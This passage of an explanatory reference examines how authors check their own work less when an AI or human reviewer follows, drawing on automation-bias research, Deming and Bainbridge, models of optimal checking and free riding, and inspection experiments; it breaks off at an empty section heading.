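# Reliance on an AI reviewer for self-correction: how people and AI agents stop checking their own work, and how to detect it

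## What does it mean to outsource error-checking to a reviewer?

Outsourcing error-checking means leaving the search for one's own mistakes to a reviewer, either deliberately or by gradually ceasing to check. Most serious work gets a second look before anyone relies on it. Editors read articles, pharmacists check prescriptions, and programmers read one another's code. AI systems now do a growing share of this reviewing, commenting on what seems wrong in a draft or program. Someone who knows that a reviewer will check their work may check it less carefully themselves, or stop checking. Engineers and psychologists were studying versions of this problem long before language models existed, mostly in factories, control rooms and cockpits.

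At present the habit is easiest to see in software. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own, to add a feature to a billing program. The agent returns four hundred lines. The programmer skims the summary and opens a pull request, a proposed change for others to approve, without ever running the program, because an AI reviewer will comment within minutes. The programmer then fixes whatever the comments point out and asks a colleague to approve the rest. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. One interviewee described a similar pattern, in which people push out what the agent wrote and expect "other people to be the checks and balances".

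The author is the person, team or AI agent that produces the work and could check it before handing it on, in this case the programmer. A reviewer is any other person or machine that checks the work, so the billing change has two, the AI reviewer and the colleague. A self-check is the author's own search for errors, made without the reviewer's findings. Here it would have meant running the program and reading the code. A check's catch rate is the share of the errors present that it finds, and an escaped error is one still in the work after every check. Suppose the four hundred lines hold ten errors and the AI reviewer finds seven, a catch rate of 70%. If the colleague finds nothing more, three errors escape. If the programmer had tested first and found six, the AI reviewer would have had only four left to find, and at the same catch rate about one would have escaped. The AI reviewer would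 also have looked less useful, because it would have caught about three errors instead of seven.

Agents make it harder to tell author from reviewer, because a programmer who reads an agent's code could be doing either a self-check or a review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied public projects on GitHub, the main host for open-source code. They found that agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. The developer is better counted as the author, having commissioned the work and had the chance to check it before passing it on.

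Two studies found no clear evidence that programmers have become more careless with AI. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 35% said they now find more problems that the code's author should have caught than they did before AI-assisted coding, and 28% said they find fewer, a difference too small to count as a change. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers and found no evidence that they put in less effort after adopting agents. But both results concern what happened once AI began to write code, and neither isolates the effect of knowing that a reviewer will check the work.

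### Withheld effort, lost skill and divided labour

An untested pull request could have any of three explanations. The programmer may have withheld effort, not bothering to look for bugs they could have found in ten minutes. They may have lost the skill to find those bugs after years of fixing only what the tools flag. Or they may have divided the labour, having learned that the AI reviewer is better at spotting some bugs, such as code that crashes on an empty field. In that case, they deliberately left that search to the reviewer and spent the time checking whether customers will pay the right amount.

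A colleague who sees only the pull request can't tell whether the author is withholding effort, has lost the skill to check, or has divided the labour with the reviewer. Switching the reviewer off and telling the author would reveal the difference. An author who had been withholding effort could start checking properly again the same day, but one who had lost the skill could not regain it that quickly, however hard they tried. An author who had divided the labour would resume the checks they had handed over, perhaps doing them a little less well than the reviewer did.

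The division of labour is harmless, and often an improvement, because someone still searches for errors, and the reviewer does it better than the author would. Withheld effort removes a search without replacing it, so any error the reviewer misses goes through. Lost skill has the same effect, and an author who can no longer find errors is also badly placed to judge whether the reviewer's comments are right.

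Code reviewers seem to be starting to divide the work with AI tools. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and interviewees credited AI tools with clearing away low-level defects. But 54% of those asked about AI review said its comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Handing over the low-level search is sensible only for people who know roughly which important issues the AI misses.

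A division of labour most easily fails when the author is wrong about what the reviewer checks. Suppose the programmer believes that the AI reviewer checks the tax rules, but it has never had access to the tax tables. Nobody is then checking the rules, and although the programmer sincerely thinks the work is shared, the result is the same as if they had stopped making the effort. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a person working with a computer must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the pair will have the troubles of a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. What the reviewer covers can also change without the author noticing, because of a new version of the reviewer or a move to an unfamiliar part of the code.

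A well-informed division of labour can also slowly erode the author's skill. Looking for the errors now left to the reviewer may have been the practice that kept the author good at finding the rest. Many programmers believe this about their own trade. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 blog posts and forum threads. It includes the proposition that people who write less code become worse at reviewing it, which they offer as a claim for others to test.

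### Who looks first

The order of the checks matters as much as who does them. Sometimes the reviewer goes first and the person sees its findings. For example, a doctor writes a prescription while software raises alerts, or a programmer reads a colleague's change with the AI's comments already in the margin. The findings steer the person's attention, and the person may assume that a line without a comment has no faults.

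In the other arrangement, the author works first, knowing that a reviewer will check the result. The reviewer has no findings yet, so only the expectation of a review can affect the author. The risk is that the author never takes care with the work.

Both can happen in a single pull request. Our programmer skipped the tests because a review was coming, then read the comments and looked only at the code they mentioned. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Hiding the comments until the programmer has read the code would keep them from steering that reading, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to test before submitting.

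### Automation bias, complacency and social loafing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It leads to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite clear evidence against it. In the billing program, the overlooked tax bug would be an omission error. Rewriting a correct line because the AI reviewer flagged it as faulty would be a commission error. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues had seen people do this and introduce new problems.

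The psychologist Linda Skitka tested how people rely on an automated aid in a simulated cockpit. In her first experiment, described in the 1990s NASA report *Automation*, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the hundred events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

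An inflated opinion of the aid doesn't explain why the students missed the events, since they rated it about 81% reliable when the true figure was 94%. They also reported putting in as much effort as the unaided group, so they don't seem to have felt themselves slacking. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, which shows that an aid can be useful even if it makes people worse at catching what it misses.

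People who use prescribing software show the same pattern. In the *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* experiment, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without alert software, and some of the missed errors could have killed a patient.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, but it has more to do with where people direct their attention than with whose judgment they accept. It sets in when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. For instance, a pilot who is busy flying by hand stops glancing at an instrument that an automatic system has monitored for months without incident. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded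 that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Both affect experts as well as novices. Practice doesn't cure complacency, and training doesn't prevent automation bias, so a warning to stay alert may not be enough.

Social loafing comes from a different line of research, on people working together. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, coined the term for a drop in individual effort due to the presence of others. They describe an earlier experiment in which blindfolded people pulled on a rope at only 90% of their solo strength when they wrongly believed that one other person was pulling too. Social loafing is the natural model for an author who knows that a reviewer will follow, but it fits only loosely. People pulling a rope all do the same thing at the same moment, and the researchers chose such tasks partly because nobody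 can divide them up, so pulling less hard is always a loss. A programmer who skips a check may be loafing or may have divided the work sensibly, and measuring effort alone can't show which.

### Deming's factories and Bainbridge's control rooms

Manufacturers faced this problem first. In his book *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming set out fourteen points for managers. The third, as the Deming Institute reproduces it, begins: "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." He argued that managers should build quality into the product from the start so that they don't need to inspect everything at the end.

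Deming objected to relying on inspection partly because of its cost and partly because of how people behave. Inspectors make mistakes, and when a product passes through several inspections, each inspector takes less responsibility for it. *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (Baudin, 2012) draws out this second point, which also applies to an author with two reviewers. Deming allowed exceptions, such as integrated circuits, which nobody knew how to make without sorting good from bad afterwards. According to Baudin, nobody knows how to now either. Car makers took Deming's advice in the 1980s and kept inspecting, but mainly to learn about and control the process rather than to filter out bad units. A programmer could use an AI reviewer in the same way, treating each comment as information about a habit to fix.

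Baudin also criticizes Deming for not distinguishing inspection, which people do fallibly, from testing, which a well-calibrated machine does the same way every time. AI review runs automatically, like a test, but like a human inspector, it can miss a serious error or object to a correct line.

Bainbridge examined what happens to the people who remain after automation, mainly in process plants but with examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the rest, monitor the automation, and take over when it fails. But skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. That operator will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. The first automated plants got by because their operators had once run the process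 by hand. Bainbridge wrote that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display, and operators won't monitor a system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log doesn't help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that if the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, it's unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it.

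She was also sceptical of the "Fitts list", the standard way of dividing labour, which gives people and machines whichever tasks each does best. It doesn't address how the two will work together or how the human will stay skilled and motivated. Her remedies included regular hands-on control and simulator practice, and she suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the largest investment in training. She based her argument on other people's studies, and the operators she discussed were monitoring machinery, not checking their own work. But she described both withheld attention and lost skill, and explained how a seemingly sensible allocation of tasks can lead to either.

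### How common AI review has become

AI review is now common in software, though the figures depend heavily on the question asked. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, November 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in both findings.

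Other estimates are both lower and higher. In an earlier 2026 report from LeadDev, 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in 2025. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, which gives its developers wide access to AI, 82% had personally used AI to review code and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a change they were reviewing.

In the survey that Kerner reported, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is added to the codebase, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying flags guards against commission errors, but people can catch the errors the tool missed only by reading the code themselves. That reading seems less thorough. 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.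 Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, the errors that reach production, and 24% track no review metrics at all.

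## When does adding a reviewer fail to reduce errors?

A reviewer fails to reduce errors when the author's self-check weakens by more than the reviewer can make up. Simple arithmetic shows how much weakening that takes. Let s be the author's catch rate and r the reviewer's. The self-check leaves a share 1 − s of the errors in the work. If the reviewer is as likely to find an error the author missed as any other, it misses a share 1 − r of what is left, so the share that escapes both checks is:

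(1 − s)(1 − r)

If a document has 100 errors and its author finds 70% of them, 30 remain. A reviewer who finds 60% of those leaves 12. But the author may check less carefully because the reviewer is there. If the author finds only 40% of the errors, 24 remain after review, so adding the reviewer has cut the total by six instead of 18. If the author finds only 20%, 32 remain, which is worse than having no reviewer.

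The reviewer stops reducing errors when the share the author finds falls to 25%. The author then leaves 75 errors and the reviewer misses 40% of them, so 30 escape, as many as before the reviewer was added. In general, if the author used to find a share s of the errors and the reviewer finds a share r of those left, the benefit disappears when the author's share falls to (s − r)/(1 − r). If r is at least as large as s, this is zero or less, so adding the reviewer can't increase the errors even if the author stops checking altogether. Careful authors have the least room to slip. With a 60% reviewer, an author who used to find 90% of their errors does worse than before once their own rate drops below 75%.

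Hospitals and airports have two people read the same mammogram or check the same bag so that the second can catch what the first misses. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that if each checker independently finds 70% of the faults, a second raises the joint rate to 91% and a third to 97.3%. She adds that people rarely work independently, because they usually know that someone else is doing the same job. Knowing this can make them careless, but sometimes they work harder to outdo a partner or make up for a weak one. Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, likewise found that a backup can either strengthen accountability or make it less clear.

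### When author and reviewer miss the same errors

The formula also assumes that the reviewer does as well on the errors the author missed as on the rest. Whether this holds depends on why the author missed them. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes random misses from misses that recur when the same person sees the same display again. A second look has a good chance of catching a random miss, which was the more common kind in the paper's search tasks. It helps much less when the author has misunderstood the client's request and the reviewer shares the misunderstanding.

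A reviewer's value therefore depends on what share it catches of the errors that remain after the self-check. In the example, the author at full effort finds 70 errors and can't see the other 30. Suppose three reviewers would each find 60 of the 100 errors in an unchecked document. An independent reviewer finds 60% of the 70 and 60% of the 30. An overlapping reviewer finds 54 of the 70 but only 6 of the 30. A complementary reviewer finds 33 of the 70 and 27 of the 30. The table shows how many errors remain after each reviewer's check, assuming that an author who takes less care misses a random selection of the 70.

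| Reviewer | Author finds 70 | Author finds 40 | Author finds 20 | Author finds none | Break-even self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 80 | 100 | – |
| Overlapping | 24 | 31 | 35 | 40 | 44% |
| Independent | 12 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 25% |
| Complementary | 3 | 19 | 29 | 40 | 19% |

With the overlapping reviewer, a drop from 70% to 40% is enough to make the result worse than the author's unaided work. All three reviewers perform identically on a document that nobody has checked, so a team that tests an AI reviewer only on unchecked drafts can't tell which of the three it has.

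### How long a careful author keeps checking

The arithmetic takes the author's catch rate as given, but authors choose how long to check. Solomon Lijo, an independent researcher, models that choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, has in mind a person checking a draft that an AI wrote, though the reasoning works just as well for a draft of one's own. The model needs five quantities:

- q is the chance that the draft contains a defect. The model allows at most one that matters.
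- V is the number of minutes the author spends checking.
- k is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect once someone has found it.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped defect costs later on.

Checking for V minutes finds a defect, if one is present, with probability 1 − exp(−V/k), a formula Lijo borrows from search theory. With k = 5, checking finds 63% of defects in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each additional five minutes finds fewer defects than the previous five.

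After V minutes, the chance that the draft still holds an unfound defect is q × exp(−V/k). One more minute has roughly a 1/k chance of finding that defect, and finding it saves c − R minutes, the difference between an escape and a repair. The extra minute is worth spending as long as it saves more than a minute on average, which is true until the remaining chance falls to

q* = k/(c − R)

In Lijo's example, R = 10 and c = 600, meaning a defect takes ten hours to undo, so q* is 5/590, or about 0.85%. An author whose draft has a higher chance of a defect than that should check it for k × ln(q/q*) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 16 minutes for a draft with a 20% chance of a defect and about 4 minutes for one with a 2% chance.

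In both cases the author stops checking at the same point, so 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect, however good or bad they were at first. A better drafter makes the work faster but no more accurate, unless its error rate drops below q*, where checking is no longer worthwhile. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects.

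All this assumes that the author knows q. Suppose instead that they believe the drafter errs m times less often than it does. They stop k × ln m minutes too early and let through m times as many defects. Each extra escape costs c − R minutes more than a repair would have, which adds k(m − 1) minutes on average. Subtracting the time saved leaves a net loss of

k(m − 1 − ln m)

With k = 5 and m = 10, the author's working time falls by about 12 minutes per draft, but the total loss, including later trouble, rises by 33.5 minutes. These figures apply to drafts with more than an 8.5% chance of a defect. On better drafts, the over-trusting author doesn't check at all and loses less. An author who distrusts the drafter by the same factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to be too suspicious than too trusting.

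The escape rate stays constant only if the chance of finding a defect follows the exponential formula and the author reads to the end. If the author stops at the first defect instead, 0.60% of drafts go out with a defect at an error rate of 30%, rather than 0.85%. The finding that over-trust never reduces escapes holds for any curve, and when Lijo misled an AI reviewer about its drafter's error rate, the reviewer did check less and miss more. Lijo hasn't tested whether the escape rate stays constant.

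### An author who expects a reviewer

Lijo's model has no second checker. This reference extends the model to include one, under three assumptions. The reviewer catches a share r of the defects that reach it, independently of the author's search. A repair takes R minutes whether it is made before or after the review. The author bears the full loss from any defect that escapes.

An author who leaves a defect in the draft no longer faces a certain loss of c minutes. With probability r, the reviewer finds it and the author spends R minutes on the repair, exactly as if they had found it themselves. Only with probability 1 − r does the defect escape. Finding it first therefore saves (1 − r)(c − R) minutes on average instead of c − R, and the author's threshold for stopping rises from q* to

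q*/(1 − r)

If a draft has a 20% chance of a defect and the reviewer catches 80% of defects, the author's threshold for stopping rises fivefold, from a remaining risk of 0.85% to 4.2%, and the author checks for about 8 minutes instead of 16. The reviewer then removes 80% of the remaining risk, which brings it back to 0.85%. The same cancellation happens at any reviewer catch rate r, provided that the author still does some checking. The reviewer saves the author time but doesn't change the quality of the finished work. The author's catch rate has fallen from 96% to 79%, which is the break-even point in the escape formula.

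This author has divided the labour sensibly, and the reviewer saves the organisation time, but it doesn't reduce errors. Errors fall only when the reviewer is good enough for the author to stop checking. Suppose the draft had a 10% chance of a defect and the reviewer caught 95% of defects. The author's threshold would then be 17%. Because the draft's 10% is already below that, the author would hand it over unchecked, and 0.5% of drafts would go out with a defect.

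Economists have found the same cancellation among people who check alongside one another. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, considers a team that watches a system for errors and whose members each suffer the full punishment if it crashes. Each member still puts in less effort as the team grows, because the others make a crash less likely. Whether the team becomes more reliable depends on the elasticity of marginal cost, which is the percentage by which the cost of a further small improvement rises when a person's chance of missing an error falls by 1%. Extra members make the team more reliable if the elasticity is above 1, make it less reliable if it is below 1, and have no effect if it is exactly 1, as in Lijo's exponential search formula. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* similarly finds that when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, adding identical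 people leaves it unchanged.

The cancellation requires the author to know the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose they believe it is 95% when it is really 80%. If a draft starts with the same 20% risk of a defect, they stop checking after less than a minute, when the remaining risk is 17%. The reviewer misses 20% of those defects instead of the expected 5%, so 3.4% of drafts go out with one, four times q*. If the risk had started at 10%, the author wouldn't have checked at all and 2% of drafts would have gone out with a defect, still more than twice q*.

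Lijo's formula for over-trust applies here with m = 4, which gives a loss of about 8 minutes per draft compared with an author who knew the true rate. Compared with having no reviewer, the author saves about 15 minutes of checking but loses about 15 minutes on average to the extra escaped errors. Even if the reviewer were free to run, there would have been no net saving and four times as many escaped errors.

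When an author and a reviewer tend to miss the same defects, more errors get through, just as they do when the author over-trusts the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of defects in raw drafts but only 60% of those that survive the author's self-check. An author who relies on the 80% figure lets through twice q*.

A reviewer can reduce errors when defects take longer to fix if they are found in review. Suppose a defect found in review takes the author an hour, because they have to reopen finished work or explain themselves to a colleague, while one they find alone still takes ten minutes. With a reviewer that catches 80% of defects, the author now stops checking at a remaining risk of 3.2% instead of 4.2%, and 0.63% of drafts go out with a defect. Quality improves because the author would rather not be caught. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*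 (2026) models this pressure in science, where researchers split their effort between claims that would survive a careful check and polish that only looks good. As checks become rarer, polish is rewarded more, and effort on the truth can fall to zero. An AI reviewer that lists mistakes privately within a minute of submission probably exerts little of this pressure, since the author can fix them with almost no extra time or embarrassment.

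### When the author doesn't pay for escapes

The least realistic of the three assumptions is that the author loses all the time that a missed defect wastes. A wrong figure in a bill mostly affects the customer and the support staff. Suppose the author loses only 100 of the 600 minutes. Working alone, they would stop checking once the risk of a defect fell to 5.6%. With a reviewer that catches 80% of defects, they wouldn't check a draft with a 20% risk at all, and 4% of such drafts would go out with a defect. The reviewer helps a little, but an author who lost all 600 minutes would have let through 0.85%.

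*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that this can happen without any bias or mistaken belief. In its model, a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result, and success matters more to the employer than to the worker. By default, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the worker can't spot the AI's errors and doing the task takes 2.5 points of effort, handing it over loses the worker 1.4 points through the lower success rate but saves the 2.5, a net gain of 1.1. The employer loses 2.6 points and values the saved effort at only 0.75, a net loss of 1.85.

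The worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a slight improvement in the AI can make them switch from doing all the work to doing none of it. Better AI can therefore lower the quality an employer gets from workers who verify badly, and the problem is worse when workers overestimate the AI.

Making the team share the losses tends not to solve this, as Holmstrom (1982) explains in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Suppose two colleagues split their proceeds equally, and an hour of checking would save the team $100. Whoever checks gets only $50 of that, so they will skip it if they value the hour at $60, even though checking would leave the pair $40 better off. Border (2004) sets out the general proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. If nobody can observe individual effort, the only way to deter shirking is to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. But a team that divides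 all its proceeds among its members can cut their total pay only by the amount it lost, which is too little to deter them all.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who can withhold more than the team lost, for instance by paying bonuses only if the result reaches a target. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that this doesn't generally work when the members dislike risk.

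An author and a human reviewer who share the blame for errors they both miss are a team of this kind. The theory fits an AI reviewer less well, because the AI has no pay to lose. Version-control records also identify who submitted a faulty line, though they can't show how long that person spent checking it. Whether managers accept "the review passed it" as an excuse probably matters more. If they do, the author's share of the loss shrinks much as it would with a human partner.

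Going first can make free riding easier. In Varian's model of two people who act in turn, the second sees how much the first has done and makes up the shortfall if they care enough, so the first can do nothing and leave all the work to the second. Acting in turn never makes the result more reliable than acting at the same time. It makes the result less reliable when the person with more to gain relative to the effort required goes first and leaves the work to someone who will settle for less. This may happen when an author whose name is on the work has a hurried colleague review it. An AI reviewer that runs the same check on every draft won't make up for an author who does less.

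### Backups that know about each other

People may also check less because they feel less responsible, whatever they stand to lose. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One of his reasons was "social shirking", in which people become less reliable because they believe others will do the work. Sagan argues, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, that safety engineers overlook this because they developed their theory of backups for machinery. Unlike a pump, a guard knows about the other guards and may become less careful because of them.

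It is hard to prove that shirking caused any particular failure. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. The design researcher Don Norman, drawing on Sagan's argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspected that the fault got through partly because so many people were checking. But it would also have got through if all of them had worked hard and none had thought to look at the switches.

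Shirking alone may also be less damaging than Sagan feared. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force that keeps growing until the public feels safe. Shirking meant that each new guard added less security, but it didn't make the site less secure. Security fell when the simulation included common-mode errors, single faults that defeat every layer of protection at once. The fault in this case was terrorists infiltrating the guards, which they had more chances to do as the force grew. Shirking then made the decline worse. The simulation used no data on real guards, so it tests the logic of Sagan's argument but can't show how large either effect is in practice.

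Sagan's best-known case combines a shared weakness with misplaced trust in a backup. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather might stiffen a rubber seal. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of a second seal behind the first. Sagan argues that the backup made the managers willing to take a greater risk, and that they never considered that the cold could stiffen both seals. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules about what counted as evidence of danger.

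## Do people check less when a reviewer has gone before them?

People often check less well after someone or something else has checked, mainly when they can see the earlier findings and have learned that those findings are nearly always right. In one experiment, they noticed fewer errors than people who worked alone, even though they searched as long and as widely. Two experiments detected no decline in checking when people couldn't see what the first check had found.

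To test whether people check less after a first reviewer, experimenters plant known errors in the work, called seeded errors, and see who finds them. Some must be errors the first reviewer missed. For example, if a robot has already marked a crack, nobody can tell whether the next person would have found it unaided, so only the unmarked cracks show whether that person checked. Skitka's cockpit simulation and the prescribing experiment both worked this way. Later experiments have also recorded where people look, and some have used a human colleague as the first reviewer.

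### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received boards that an industrial robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The arm moved over the boards but inspected nothing, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves.

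Everyone saw the same 320 pictures, containing 96 defects, over about an hour and a half. The robot's marks covered every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed five in the last 80, so the robot's overall catch rate was 94.8%. The students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (85%), and the students who came after the robot found 3.30 (66%).

The researchers had expected the second group to cut corners measurably. They blurred the pictures, so students had to move a small window across each one with the mouse to see any part sharply. The software recorded how much of the board each student uncovered and how long it took. Neither figure differed between the groups. Both uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11 as they got used to the task. Both also said afterwards that they had worked hard and felt responsible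 for the result.

The time and area measures did not show the loss because they cover only the first part of a search. To find a crack, a student has to uncover the right spot, look at it, and compare it with what a sound board looks like. A student can keep moving the window at a steady pace with little thought, and the mouse data look the same whether or not the student makes the comparison. The window was also a fifth of the picture's width, so a student could uncover a defect while looking at something else inside it.

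Cymek and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and cite earlier cases. In one experiment, people working with an automated assistant called up the information that would have exposed its error, but they missed the error and afterwards didn't know what the information had been. In another, airline pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong. Haste is unlikely to explain the circuit board result, because the students who worked alone went just as fast and found about 80% of all the defects.

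The rarity of defects might explain some of this. Before the robot's first miss, the students who followed it had looked through 240 pictures with no defects left to find, while the others had been finding defects all along. People tend to miss what they're searching for when it rarely appears, and airports counter this by inserting pictures of fake threats into baggage X-rays. The experiment can't separate this effect from trust in the robot or a loss of motivation. These causes also occur together in ordinary work, because a reliable reviewer always makes the remaining errors rare.

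The finding is based on 42 people and five defects. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07, so chance is a plausible explanation. Scores varied much more among the students who followed the robot, which suggests that some stayed fully alert while others missed most of the defects.

Even so, the robot and student together missed far fewer defects than a student alone. A student working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects, while the pair missed about 1.7, assuming the student left the robot's correct marks in place. If the students who followed the robot had stayed as alert as the others, the pair would have missed about 0.8, so the lapse roughly doubled a very small number of missed defects.

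### Double checks with and without the first person's marks

A human colleague who checks first can have a similar effect, but it seems to depend on whether the second person sees what the first one found (a nonblinded review) or doesn't (a blinded review). Cymek tested blinded and nonblinded review in separate experiments, with 60 and 57 people, using pictures made to resemble mammograms. Participants had to find the letter E in visual noise and ignore the letter F. An E appeared in only a tenth of the 320 pictures, and a coloured frame warned people who were taking too long.

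Some people worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In the blinded experiment, second inspectors saw clean pictures. In the nonblinded one, they saw marks that Cymek had scripted to look like their partner's. The marks were correct throughout the first 240 pictures and absent from the last 80, so the partner appeared to miss the nine Es there. The table gives the averages; a block is a quarter of the pictures.

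| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: area searched | 89% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| Blinded: targets found, of 9 per block | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Nonblinded: area searched | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Nonblinded: seconds per picture | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Nonblinded: targets found, of 9 in last block | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
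| Nonblinded: false alarms in all | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

The blinded inspectors showed no sign of social loafing. They searched as much of each picture as people working alone, took as long, and found at least as many targets. Together, a pair found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two people who each find 40% independently should find about 64% between them, so merely knowing about the other inspector didn't reduce how many targets these pairs found.

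In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each picture than first inspectors. But they were only 0.6 seconds faster than people working alone and found almost as many of the nine unmarked targets, and neither difference was statistically significant. This comparison therefore doesn't show that people slack off when they go second. About two thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors came from first inspectors taking longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew a colleague would see their marks. That difference also fell short of significance, though narrowly.

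Second inspectors did raise far fewer false alarms than anyone else, which suggests they had become reluctant to add marks of their own. They were also somewhat less inclined than first inspectors to say they had worked as hard as they would have alone, though the difference fell just short of significance. Cymek suspects they deliberately adopted a "quick-check mentality". That would differ from what happened with the circuit boards, where the students who missed more reported as much effort as the rest.

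*Sequential human redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) found a much larger drop in an earlier pair of experiments. People did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including checking product quality. Second checkers who could see the ratings of an almost faultless colleague checked less and less often, and they missed more defects than people working alone. They didn't put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone, so this was hardly a sensible division of labour. When second checkers couldn't see the ratings, they checked as much as people working alone. People in the first position didn't loaf in either version. This null result matters for authors who expect a review, since they also go first.

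Cymek thinks the heavier workload in the chemical plant may explain the difference, which would agree with the older research on complacency. But the plant experiments may also have found more loafing partly because it was easier to detect there. People in the plant could skip a quality check, and the researchers could count how often they did, while people inspecting a picture had to look it over anyway and could only pay less attention.

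Pairs still found more than individuals in all four of these experiments, blinded or not, but pairs don't always do better. In Cymek's earlier *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system at the same time as a partner. Those who expected no individual feedback cross-checked the system less and found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did have an advantage. Two older aviation studies also found that two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals, but they didn't measure effort.

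How good the first checker is also matters. In a document-checking study that Cymek reviews, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In another, people inspected ultrasound images of a copper component after a first inspector who had caught only 66% of the flaws. Some had heard that this inspector was highly experienced, but they found just as many flaws as those who hadn't. They apparently gave more weight to what they saw of the inspector's work than to the reputation.

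Evidence from real hospitals is less clear. Some studies found a small gain in detected cancers when two radiologists read mammograms one after the other, and others found none. One found that blinded reading had a marginal advantage over nonblinded reading but produced slightly more false alarms. None of the studies measured how hard the radiologists searched, so they can't show whether loafing reduced the gain.

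### Developers who start from an AI's review

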